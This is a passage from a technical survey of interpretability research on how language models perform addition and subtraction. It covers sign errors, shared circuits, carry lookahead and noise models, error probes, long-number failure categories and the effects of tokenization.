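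The paper concludes that the models represent the sign and fail to express it. The probe results support the weaker claim that information about which number is larger reaches the last layer. As with sums, a linear probe could do the calculation itself, here by comparing the operands' rough sizes. Rough sizes are enough for high accuracy because only about 1% of random pairs below 1,000 differ by 5 or less. A probe at chance on those pairs and correct on the rest would score about 99.5%.

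A model that gets the size right may still not have worked out the sign. The cosines are the same for 36−59 and 59−36, so in principle a model could find 23 from them without working out which number is larger. Or it could work out the sign, use it to get from 77 to 23, and then give the minus token too low a logit. A negative answer takes at least two tokens, and a model that starts with a digit has already left out the sign. Comparing the logits of the minus sign and the first digit when the model predicts the first answer token, layer by layer, would help to separate these possibilities.

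Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) made a similar comparison in longer written solutions in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They collected cases where five open models wrote one wrong sign while computing a determinant (a sum of signed products of the entries in a square table of numbers) or an integral. They replayed each solution up to that sign and used the logit lens to find the layer where the written sign had its largest lead over the other sign. In 70% to 100% of the clear cases, depending on the model and task, that layer was in the last quarter of the model.

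As a control, the five models were given 48 plain subtractions, such as 476−675, and told to show their steps and include the sign. They wrote 237 of 240 signs correctly. In four of the models, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers every time, usually at the final layer. In Gemma-3-27B, it peaked that late in only 22 of the 48 cases, and in 25 others it peaked at layer 5 of 62. A late peak shows when the sign becomes visible as an output, but the model may have compared the numbers much earlier, possibly in the steps it had already written.

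They then tried to remove wrong minus signs by subtracting a "minus" direction from the late layers. At the strongest setting, this changed between 28% and 81% of the wrong minus signs to plus signs in four of the models, depending on the task. A random direction of the same size changed 1 in 923. But in Llama-3.3-70B's determinants, the edit also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs, and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction evidently represents writing a minus sign, whether or not one is correct.

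In the fifth model, Phi-4-14B, the same edit changed only 3% to 4% of the wrong signs, even though the sign was at least as easy to locate as in the other models. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, and on determinants the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits. So a clearly readable sign direction may have little control over the output.

The models also produced the sign in different ways. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the MLPs in layers 75 and 78 pushed towards minus whether the model was writing plus or minus, while layer 77 pushed towards plus when that was the answer. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 strengthened whichever sign was already ahead. Across the five models, wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by about two to one. The error in bare subtraction goes the other way, so language models don't simply have a general bias against writing minus signs.

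### Shared heads and disputed neurons

Does a model subtract with the same parts it uses to add? The published answers range from almost entirely to hardly at all:

| Study | Model | Components | How they were ranked | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B | Attention heads | Effect on the right answer's logit | "almost the same" heads |
| Nikankin and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3-8B | Neurons | Effect on the answers' probabilities | About 55% of each operator's neurons, by the paper's own count |
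| Baeumel and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3-8B | Neurons | How well activity distinguishes pairs of digits | 9% to 20% |

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions with no operation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They patched one head at a time from the second kind of prompt into the first. Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect, and these were mostly in layers 12 to 17. Some attended to the operands and others to the operator. Addition and subtraction relied on nearly the same heads, though the size of each head's effect differed.

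The choice of model doesn't explain why the neuron results look so different, because Llama-3-8B also shares heads between operations. In that model, the three heads that fetch the operands and the operator appear in the circuits for all four operators. Baeumel and colleagues found that the operands reach the final position at layers 15 and 16 in both addition and subtraction.

We would also expect shared heads even if the calculations differed, since a head that copies 36 to the end of the prompt is useful whatever the model does with the number next. When Zhang and colleagues tested exponentiation, they found five important heads, including the same operand and operator heads, but this overlap does not show that the model adds and raises to powers by the same method.

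The neurons are more informative because they help combine the operands. Baeumel and colleagues repeated their swaps of digit-specific neurons on subtraction. For example, copying the units neurons' activity from 578−416=162 into 578−231=347 should change the answer to 342. In Llama-3-8B, the swaps produced the intended answer 49% of the time for the units digit, 19.5% for the tens and 51% for the hundreds. The rates for addition were 51%, 33% and 68.5%. So both operations have neurons that separately affect each digit, though these may or may not be the same neurons.

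To compare them, Baeumel and colleagues gave each neuron a Fisher score. For the units column, they grouped the problems by their pair of units digits, such as 7 and 1, and calculated

F = Σ n(c) (μ(c) − μ)² / Σ n(c) σ²(c)

where n(c) is the number of problems with digit pair c, μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity on them, and μ is its overall mean. A high score means that the neuron's activity depends mostly on that digit pair. Among the top 100 neurons in each of ten layers, addition and subtraction shared an average of 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. The researchers conclude that the circuits are largely distinct.

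That conclusion is open to doubt, partly because an overlap of 9.2% is well above chance. Two random lists of 100 from a layer's roughly 14,000 neurons would share less than 1%. The scores for the two operations also come from different digit pairs. They use only columns without carrying or borrowing, which rules out 9 and 6 in addition and 1 and 7 in subtraction. Only 30 of the 55 pairs possible in each operation occur in both, so a neuron that worked identically in the two could still rank high in one list and low in the other.

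Some of the lists also appear to be too short. For the tens digit in layer 15, addition and subtraction share exactly two neurons, whether the comparison covers the top 50 or the top 1,000. Two full lists of 1,000 would share about 70 neurons by chance, so these lists can't both be full. Probably too few neurons passed some threshold to fill one of them, but the calculation still divided by the full length. The same pattern appears in several other layers, especially for tens, so the published percentages likely understate the overlap.

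The causal ranking by Nikankin and colleagues gives a much higher figure for the same model and the same kind of component, 55% compared with 20%. Their count covers all four operators, so the figure for addition and subtraction alone may differ. But the gap is so large that much of it must come from the difference between the tests, because a Fisher score finds neurons that respond to digits, while patching finds neurons that affect the answer.

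Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that such comparisons depend strongly on the choice of components and test. They looked for circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions but not subtraction, in five models. When they used heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on how they ranked the components. With neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. So circuits made of large components can overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks. But most of that overlap came from MLP layers, so the result applies only partly to the heads in LLaMA2-7B.

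Their neuron circuits were also unstable. When two ranking methods were applied to the same task, the resulting lists shared only 16% of the neurons that appeared on either list. We therefore can't conclude much from the 19% overlap between addition and subtraction until we know how much the neurons found from two samples of addition problems would overlap under the same test.

After the calculation, the model seems to represent the answers to addition and subtraction in a common format. Naganna and colleagues trained a single linear probe on answers from all four operators, and it reached 92.4% accuracy in Llama-3-8B at layer 29. Some agreement is inevitable this close to the output, because the model has to produce the same token for 23 whichever operation it used. The probe first passed 50% at layer 19, which is better evidence of a shared format within the calculation.

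The circles suggest a way to test whether addition and subtraction also share the step in between. On circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, subtracting 36 is the same rotation as adding 64. If a model reuses its addition neurons after reversing the second angle, its periodic neurons should respond to 59−36 as they do to 59+64, while neurons that track the size of the result should respond differently. The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B would be good ones to test, since all their periods divide 100.

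## Explaining and predicting errors in carrying

A model that writes one digit per token starts with the leading digit, but carries move from right to left. In 252+163=415, the tens digits add up to 11, so the hundreds column receives a 1 whatever the units are. In 246+155=401, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds column receives a 1 only if the units produce a carry. They do, because 6+5 is 11, and the first digit is therefore 4. With 153 instead of 155, the sum would be 399 and the first digit 3. The model therefore needs information about the units column before it writes the first digit.

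### A rule that looks one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models estimate the carry from the next column alone. For two operands, the rule works like this:

1. Add the two digits in the current column.
2. Add the two digits in the next column to the right, and call the total t.
3. If t is 8 or less, assume no carry. If t is 10 or more, assume a carry of 1.
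4. If t is 9, choose between 0 and 1 at random.
5. Add the carry to the current column's total and write the last digit of the result.

They tested it on 100 three-digit problems of each of five kinds. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right:

| Kind of problem | Example | Tens total | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
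| Units carry, which stops at the tens | 236+125=361 | 5 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens carry | 252+163=415 | 11 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, units carry | 246+155=401 | 9 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, no carry | 256+142=398 | 9 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma, which write answers one digit at a time, have trouble only with the two kinds of problem where the rule gives at best a guess. Llama-3-8B, which writes the whole answer as one token, has no trouble with any kind.

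But a random guess would be right only 50% of the time, and these models score 71% to 86%, so they must have some information about the units. Probe results also support this. While Mistral and Gemma were writing the hundreds digit, probes for the units digit of the answer stayed below 24% accuracy, which is poor but well above the 10% expected by chance. The model only has to represent whether the units add up to 10 or more, and a probe for that might be more accurate than one for the exact digit.

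Llama-3-8B has a similar weakness when a carry crosses from one token to another. It writes the answer to 111,382+111,634 as 223 and then 016, so it needs the carry from the second group before it has written that group. Accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply when, as in this example, the hundreds digits totaled 9 and the carry came from further right, but it stayed high when the hundreds digits produced a carry by themselves. The test had no matching problems with a total of 9 and no carry from further right, so a general bias against carrying would cause the same drop.

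### Adding more than two numbers

With more operands, the incoming carry can be larger and more totals become ambiguous. If four numbers have a tens total of 28, the hundreds column receives 2 or 3, depending on the units. For k operands, the general rule chooses at random between

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t+m)/10⌋, where m = ⌊9k/10⌋

Here m is the largest carry that the next column could itself receive. If the two values are equal, there is nothing to guess.

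Baeumel and colleagues calculate the rule's expected accuracy by counting totals. Two digits can have 19 different totals, from 0 to 18, and only one of them is ambiguous, which gives 97.4%. But the totals are not equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the rule has to guess 10% of the time and should be right 95% of the time. For two to ten operands with random digits, the corrected formula is

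accuracy = 1 − (k−1)/20

The random guess also throws information away. If three numbers have a tens total of 9, the units column passes on at least 1 in 78% of cases, so a model that saw only the tens column should guess that there is a carry. The table compares both versions of the rule with the models' accuracy on the hundreds digit, given one solved example in the prompt:

| Operands | Random guess | Likelier carry | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
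|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 95.5% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 95.1% | 83.9% | 70.8% |

Baeumel and colleagues say that performance matches the rule's limits precisely, but the corrected figures don't support this. Gemma does better than the random version throughout, and Mistral does worse from four operands on. A model limited to one column could also stay above 95% by guessing sensibly, so the limit alone doesn't explain the steep decline. The five kinds of two-operand problem are better evidence, because they show which carries cause trouble. (In some frontier models adding long numbers, Bie and colleagues found that errors at what they call close carries often fit an independent coin flip at each one.)

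### Changing a digit without its carry

Llama-3-8B's whole-number format doesn't force it to treat the columns separately, but in *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found largely distinct groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in this model, as well as in Llama-3-70B and OLMo 2 7B. The groups are large, taking up about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama-3-8B.

The swaps described earlier, which often changed only the matching digit of the answer, involved no carrying. The researchers then tested Llama-3-8B with swaps that should cause a carry. They gave the model 347+231=578 but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 347+415=762, where 7+5 makes 12. The answer should become 582 if the units neurons also control the carry, or 572 if they control only the last digit.

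Across 200 such pairs, the probability rose most for answers like 572 and much less for answers like 582. The same happened one column further left. When the tens neurons received their activity from 347+482=829, the model's output shifted towards 528 rather than 628. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

This result is less surprising because they chose the neurons using only problems without carries, so a neuron that fires for a carry would have been inactive and could not have been selected. The swap also left the original operands available at "=", so any mechanism that works out the carry directly from the operands would still have received 7 and 1. The rough-size pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one way a model could do this without a carrying step. To find neurons for the carry itself, researchers could compare pairs of units digits such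 as 1+1 and 7+5, which give the same last digit but differ in the carry.

The same problem affects their result for Gemma 2 9B. At the step where the model writes the hundreds digit, they found many neurons for the hundreds column, a shorter-lived group for the tens and none for the units. This fits a one-column lookahead, but they would again have missed a neuron that detects a carry from the units.

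Yan's probes showed that carries are easy to read from a model's vectors, but controlling them has proved much harder. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to control them in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which wrote out its working. Dalton paired problems in which one had a carry into a given column and the other did not, chosen so that reversing the carry should change only that column's digit.

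Swapping a learned part of the vector produced the expected answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs in the final model, and in 1.6% at an earlier stage of its training. Copying the full activations from one layer, at the eight tokens before the column's calculation, never worked, and pushing the vectors along the directions used by the carry probes failed. The model may spread the carry over many places, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong ones. Dalton notes that no earlier study had found a representation that can be edited to change a digit and correctly update the resulting carry.

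Small models are easier to analyze. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that two-layer models trained only on addition have a dedicated part for each step of carrying, but it reports only suggestive similarities in three large language models.

### The carry as a noisy estimate

Instead of a fixed lookahead, a model might estimate the combined effect of all the columns to the right, with limited precision. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose this for Qwen3-4B, which they gave 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They separate each digit of the answer into two hidden quantities: the raw sum, which is the total of the digits in that column, and the incoming carry. To describe how close the other columns come to producing a carry, they define a "carry potential":

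Φ = r(1)/10 + r(2)/100 + r(3)/1000 + …

where r(1) is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r(2) that of the column after it, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit in our three examples, this gives

- 252+163: Φ = 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.15, so the carry is 1
- 246+155: Φ = 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, so the carry is 1
- 256+142: Φ = 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so the carry is 0

The last two are hard because they are so close to 1. Suppose the model rounds down an estimate of Φ that has random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of an error is

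P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1−δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Wen and colleagues fitted this formula to Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors and got σ of about 0.05, with an R² of 0.80. Errors were common when Φ was near a whole number and rare halfway between. At this noise level, the chance of an error is about 0.1% for 252+163 and 42% for 246+155.

The noise account also fits the scores of Mistral and Gemma better than random guessing does. With σ = 0.05, we expect about 69% accuracy on problems with a tens total of 9 and a units carry, and 76% on those without a carry. The models scored between 71% and 86%. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from a different model and longer problems.

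The two accounts make different predictions for some problems. Suppose three numbers have a total of 8 in the next column and 5 in the column after it, so Φ is about 0.85. A model using the one-column rule would have to guess, because a carry could raise the total of 8 to 10. The noise account predicts almost no errors, since 0.85 is three standard deviations below 1. The narrow peaks in Qwen3-4B's error rate fit the noise account better, so this model evidently uses more than one column.

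The noise grew quickly with the number of operands, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The formula describes this growth but doesn't explain it. The formula also fitted Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B reasonably well, with noise levels of 0.05 and 0.07.

### Errors between neighbouring digits

Wen and colleagues also examined how the final layer of Qwen3-4B arranges these quantities at the fifth digit of the answer, where the true carry could be 0, 1 or 2. The vectors formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write, and each cluster was subdivided by the incoming carry.

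Vectors whose raw sums end in the same digit lay along a path through neighbouring clusters. If the raw sum ends in 3, for example, the path runs from 3 with no carry, to 4 with a carry of 1, to 5 with a carry of 2. Most errors lay between clusters on these paths. About 93% of the wrong digits were off by one, as we would expect if the model usually gets the raw sum right and the carry wrong. The clearest plots come from a method that reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances, but distances in the full space showed the same ordering.

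To test whether position along a path affects the output, they took the direction from the average vector for "4, carry 1" to the average vector for "5, carry 2". They then pushed individual vectors along it until the digit flipped:

| Digit written | Correct digit | Φ | Push needed to flip the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |

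The wrong digits flipped more easily than the right ones, so they were closer to the boundary. But this is weak evidence about how the model computes the carry, because the change came just before the model converts its final vector to logits. At that point, moving from a typical "4" towards a typical "5" would raise the logit of 5 under almost any account of the mechanism. A stronger test would change the carry in an earlier layer, around layer 24 of 36, where probes for the raw sum and the carry suddenly improve.

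### Detecting and correcting mistakes from inside

If the correct carry is still present when a model writes the wrong digit, a probe might detect the mistake. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tried this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums with results below 1000. The model got 1.04% of about 320,000 sums wrong. All but one of the 3,329 wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, but only 16% had a wrong units digit. We would expect this if most of the errors arise because the first digit depends on a later carry, though Sun and colleagues did not sort them by type of carry.

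One set of probes, trained at "=", predicted the digit the model would write, and another predicted the correct digit. The training data was 800 problems, some of which the model got right and some wrong. Both sets exceeded 90% accuracy in the late layers. Error detectors, which predict whether the model's first digit will be right, also exceeded 90%, and some came close to 95%.

However, a probe could do this well without finding the correct answer. Suppose nearly all the errors occur when the tens digits total 9. Only about 10% of correctly solved problems have that total. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a detector that checked only for a total of 9 would be about 95% accurate. A probe for the correct digit could use the same shortcut by choosing, when the total is 9, whichever of the two possible digits the model is not about to write. To rule this out, researchers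 would have to train and test the probes only on problems whose tens digits total 9, including both right and wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues considered another objection, that the probes might do the addition themselves. Other probes could already read the operands' digits at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the answer succeeded only in much later layers. This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model might not represent the operands in a format that is easier to add until those later layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the answer, which would fit the noise account.

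The detectors also worked on written solutions to word problems, with about 85% accuracy. Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the steps that one detector flagged as suspicious, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. With the best prompts, the model fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all the right ones unchanged. Detecting an error is evidently much easier than getting the model to correct it. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen3-4B, it fixed almost no errors and lowered overall accuracy.

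Wen and colleagues had more success by changing the digit directly. They used one probe to estimate the last digit of the raw sum and another to estimate Φ. If the model's digit did not match the raw sum plus a plausible carry, they replaced it with one that did. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%, fixing 30% of the wrong digits and preserving 98% of the right ones.

They also took a stricter version of the method, which scored 86.7%, and replaced each probe's estimate with the true value. Using the true raw sum raised accuracy to 90.5%, while using the true carry raised it to 96.0%. This is good evidence that carries cause most of the errors, because the model's information about the column itself is much more reliable than its information about the carry.

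### What a diagnostic test set should contain

The number of carries in a problem is not enough to predict errors. *Tokenization counts* found no clear relation between the number of carries and accuracy in the models it tested. In Dalton's tests, problems in which a carry ran through every column were the easiest, with 97% to 100% correct. The hardest, with 66% to 74% correct, had digits that suggested carrying but no long chain of carries. The long-chain problems included 9999+1, which a model may have memorized, so a good test set needs more varied long chains.

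The most useful items are pairs that differ in one digit but need a different leading digit:

| Kind of problem | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Next column settles the carry | 252+163=415, 236+125=361 | Measures accuracy when no lookahead beyond one column is necessary |
| Total of 9, close to the boundary | 246+153=399, 246+154=400 | Tests whether the model uses the units |
| Total of 9, further from the boundary | 250+140=390, 249+159=408 | Distinguishes noise from a fixed lookahead |
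| Long chain | 2748+3251=5999, 2748+3257=6005 | Tests lookahead over several columns |
| High digits but no chain | 2819+3427=6246 | Detects models that carry too readily |
| Carry between three-digit tokens | 111,382+111,614=222,996, 111,382+111,634=223,016 | Tests models such as Llama 3 across a token boundary |

Each kind should have as many problems with a carry as without one, so that a model can't score well by always making the same guess. The third kind should have many examples. A one-column rule predicts that 246+154 and 249+159 are equally hard, while the noise account predicts that the second is easier because its Φ is 1.08 instead of 1.00.

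Researchers should also record the wrong answers, since a missed carry and a random slip can lower accuracy equally. Interventions should be tested on pairs such as 347+231 and 347+415, where changing the units digit should also change the tens digit. Replacing the units digit of 231 with that of 415 gives 347+235, so only 582 should count as a full success.

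## Diagnosing failures on long numbers

A model adding two 60-digit numbers can get a carry wrong, misalign the digits, or stop writing at the wrong place. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published a way to distinguish these failures using only the model's answers.

One addition test used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer", with 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. It covered seven settings: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. Accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers in every setting except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

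### Sorting the wrong answers

The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove commas from the reply and take the string of digits closest to the correct sum. If the two are identical, the answer is correct.
2. If the string is at least 50% longer than the correct sum, call it runaway output. Some models wrote thousands of digits.
3. Add the operands again with one of them shifted by 1 to 10 places in either direction. If the answer has the same first six digits as any of these 20 sums, and isn't just a copy of an operand, call it misaligned.
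4. Otherwise, find the leftmost wrong digit and add up the column to its right, including any carry into that column. If the digit is 1 too high and the column totals 9, or 1 too low and the column totals 10, call it a close-carry error.
5. Put everything else under "other".

For example, 555555+123456 is 679011. If the second number slips one place to the right, the model is in effect adding 5555550 and 123456, which gives 5679006:

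| Shift of the second number | Sum | Result | First six digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 555555+123456 | 679011 | 679011 |
| One place right | 5555550+123456 | 5679006 | 567900 |
| Two places right | 55555500+123456 | 55678956 | 556789 |
| One place left | 555555+1234560 | 1790115 | 179011 |

Step 3 compares only six digits because models often make further mistakes after a slip. A random answer would match one of the 20 shifted sums about 0.002% of the time, so a match is strong evidence of a shift.

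In 246+155=401, the tens column totals 4+5+1 = 10, so an answer of 301 counts as a close-carry error. A random wrong digit would meet the condition in step 4 only about 2% of the time.

Close columns include more than the columns where the one-digit lookahead rule requires a guess. A column whose own digits add up to 8 is also close if it receives a carry, and so is one whose digits add up to 10 if it doesn't. In random sums, about 19% of columns are close, roughly twice as many as require a guess. Sorting the errors by the sum of the column's own digits would therefore test the rule, which predicts no errors where that sum is 8 or 10.

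The procedure can mislabel some shifts. In a six-digit sum, a shift of three places gives a nine-digit result, which step 2 has already labelled as runaway. On long numbers, a shift that starts halfway through leaves the first six digits correct, so the answer is usually labelled "other". Repeating step 3 from the first wrong digit onward would catch many of these cases.

### Which errors the 2025 models made

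The table shows the share of each model's wrong answers that were either misaligned or close-carry errors, and how far the misaligned answers were usually shifted:

| Model | Share explained | Usual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place |
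| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Only 3% of the answers that fitted at least one of these patterns fitted both, so the order of steps 3 and 4 makes little difference. On numbers of 40 to 80 digits, answers with a close-carry error usually differed from the correct sum in only a few digits, while misaligned answers differed in many.

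These categories don't cover the errors that remain when a model runs code. Diagnosing those requires a record of the tool calls.

### Do close carries fail independently?

Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happens at the others. It then gets a sum with n close columns right with probability

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and ten close columns, which correspond to about 50 digits, the probability of no error in those columns is 0.95^10 = 0.599, or about 60%.

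Bie and colleagues tested this model on sums with exactly 15 close columns, typically about 75 digits long. They kept only the sums that a language model got right or got wrong through a close carry, and set p to match its accuracy on those sums. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly i close carries are correct before the first error is p(1−p)^i. The observed positions of the first error often followed this pattern closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other language models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close column.

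This is reasonable evidence that one close carry doesn't affect the next. But n was always 15, so the test shows where errors occur but not how accuracy changes as n grows.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked at how accuracy changes with length and found that a constant chance of error per output token fitted poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up over the whole number, and that the answer goes wrong when the largest accumulated error crosses a threshold. If the error can point in q independent directions and its typical size grows in proportion to the length c, then

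accuracy = P(χ²(q) < q / (r c²))

where χ²(q) is the sum of the squares of q standard normal variables and r measures the noise. With q = 2, this simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(r c²)). The table compares the two models after setting r so that they agree at 50 digits:

| Digits | Independent errors, p = 0.05 | Accumulated noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77% | 97% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 36% | 20% |

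Accumulated noise gives near-perfect accuracy on short numbers and then a steep fall, while independent errors reduce accuracy from the start.

With thinking enabled, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 followed Raju and Netrapalli's formula on ordinary addition, but Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods at different lengths. When they prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition", all three models followed the formula. But the formula has two adjustable numbers, and it fitted about as well when the researchers assumed that noise grows with the square root of length. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that attention errors cause the failures.

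Varying the number of close columns while keeping the length at 60 digits could separate the two explanations. If each of the n close columns independently has probability p of an error, accuracy should fall as (1−p)^n. If only the length matters, accuracy should stay the same.

### How the digits are grouped

Many models read long numbers in groups of three digits. If the tokenizer groups digits from the left, 8234+5678=13912 becomes 823|4 + 567|8 = 139|12. The first token of each operand covers the thousands, hundreds and tens, but the first token of the answer covers the ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds. Adding the first tokens gives 823+567 = 1390, and the carry from 4+8 makes it 1391. The answer's first token holds only three digits, 139, so the final 1 becomes the first digit of the next token.

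Singh and Strouse measured the effect of digit grouping in *Tokenization counts*, using the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They inserted commas, as in 8,234, to make the models group digits from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy on 7- to 9-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", helped about as much, so the gain didn't come from the familiarity of commas. Separators that grouped digits from the left didn't help, so the extra tokens don't explain the gain either.

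GPT-3.5 struggled almost exclusively with sums longer than both operands. With the standard grouping, it got only 8.25% of these right. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In our example, the fourth digit is the 1 that is pushed into the second token, which is probably why this position was so hard.

GPT-5 also groups digits from the left, and Bie and colleagues found that its accuracy peaked at lengths divisible by three, where the operands split into three-digit tokens with no shorter token at the end. The rate of misaligned answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three digits. Claude's tokenizer is not public, but its token counts grow by one for every three digits. Gemini and Gemma, which apparently use one token per digit, showed no such pattern.

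GPT-5's pattern probably has a different cause from GPT-3.5's. In 823456+567890=1391346, the operands split evenly into 823|456 and 567|890, but the answer has an extra digit and splits into 139|134|6. About 60% of random sums of two equally long numbers gain a digit this way. If the extra digit were the main problem for GPT-5, lengths divisible by three would have no obvious advantage. Comparing sums that gain a digit with sums that don't, at each operand length, would show whether the extra digit still contributes to the errors.

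When models misalign digits, they usually seem to be off by one token. The shift is usually three digits in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, and one digit in models that tokenize each digit separately. The single-digit models also made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because they have three times as many tokens to align.

Some developers now group digits from the right. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that splits 1234567 into 1|234|567 and cites Singh and Strouse's result as the reason. With this grouping, our example becomes 8|234 + 5|678 = 13|912, and each token covers the same places in all three numbers.

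Few studies report how their models split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 for their tokenization study, and only 11 reported it. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

### What researchers have seen inside models

The evidence above comes from prompts and answers. An answer of 5679006 matches a shifted sum but doesn't show that the model combined the wrong digits internally.

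Wen and colleagues used probes on Qwen3-4B and traced most wrong digits to the carry. The minority with a wrong column total were arranged much less regularly in the model's internal vectors. These results are some internal evidence for the close-carry label, but they come from a small model adding three 10-digit numbers, not a frontier model adding two 80-digit ones.

The misalignment label has no comparable support yet. Gemma 3 27B would be a good test model because its weights are public and it usually misaligns digits by one position. Researchers could check which digits its attention heads copy just before a misaligned answer, then patch in the correct digit and see whether the answer becomes correct.

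The evidence on tokenization is of intermediate strength. Adding commas to numbers changes the input but doesn't intervene directly on the model's internals. Baeumel and colleagues have controlled evidence about those internals only from small transformers trained on three-digit sums, and they call the evidence from full-sized models indirect.

In one case, the mechanism is known because an AI agent wrote it. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had a coding agent add new attention heads and neurons to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its 0.5B sibling without any training. The unmodified 1.5B model got at most 2% of problems right at 17 digits or more, while all ten modified models scored 100% on 100 random problems at each length up to 30 digits. However, the agent reported that the modified models can fail when the digits in each of five to eight consecutive columns add up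 to 9. Only about one random 30-digit sum in 4,000 contains five such columns in a row, so perfect scores on random problems are little evidence that a model handles long carry chains.

### Scores from late 2026

Newer models have largely overtaken the results for GPT-5 and its contemporaries. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested several on October 31, 2026, with high reasoning effort and a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. The table shows how many of 20 sums each model got right at each length. The last column gives the number of 1,000-digit problems on which it ran out of tokens:

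| Model | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits | Out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Replies that run out of tokens need their own category because they provide no evidence about carrying or alignment. Most failures of Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1,000 digits were of this kind.

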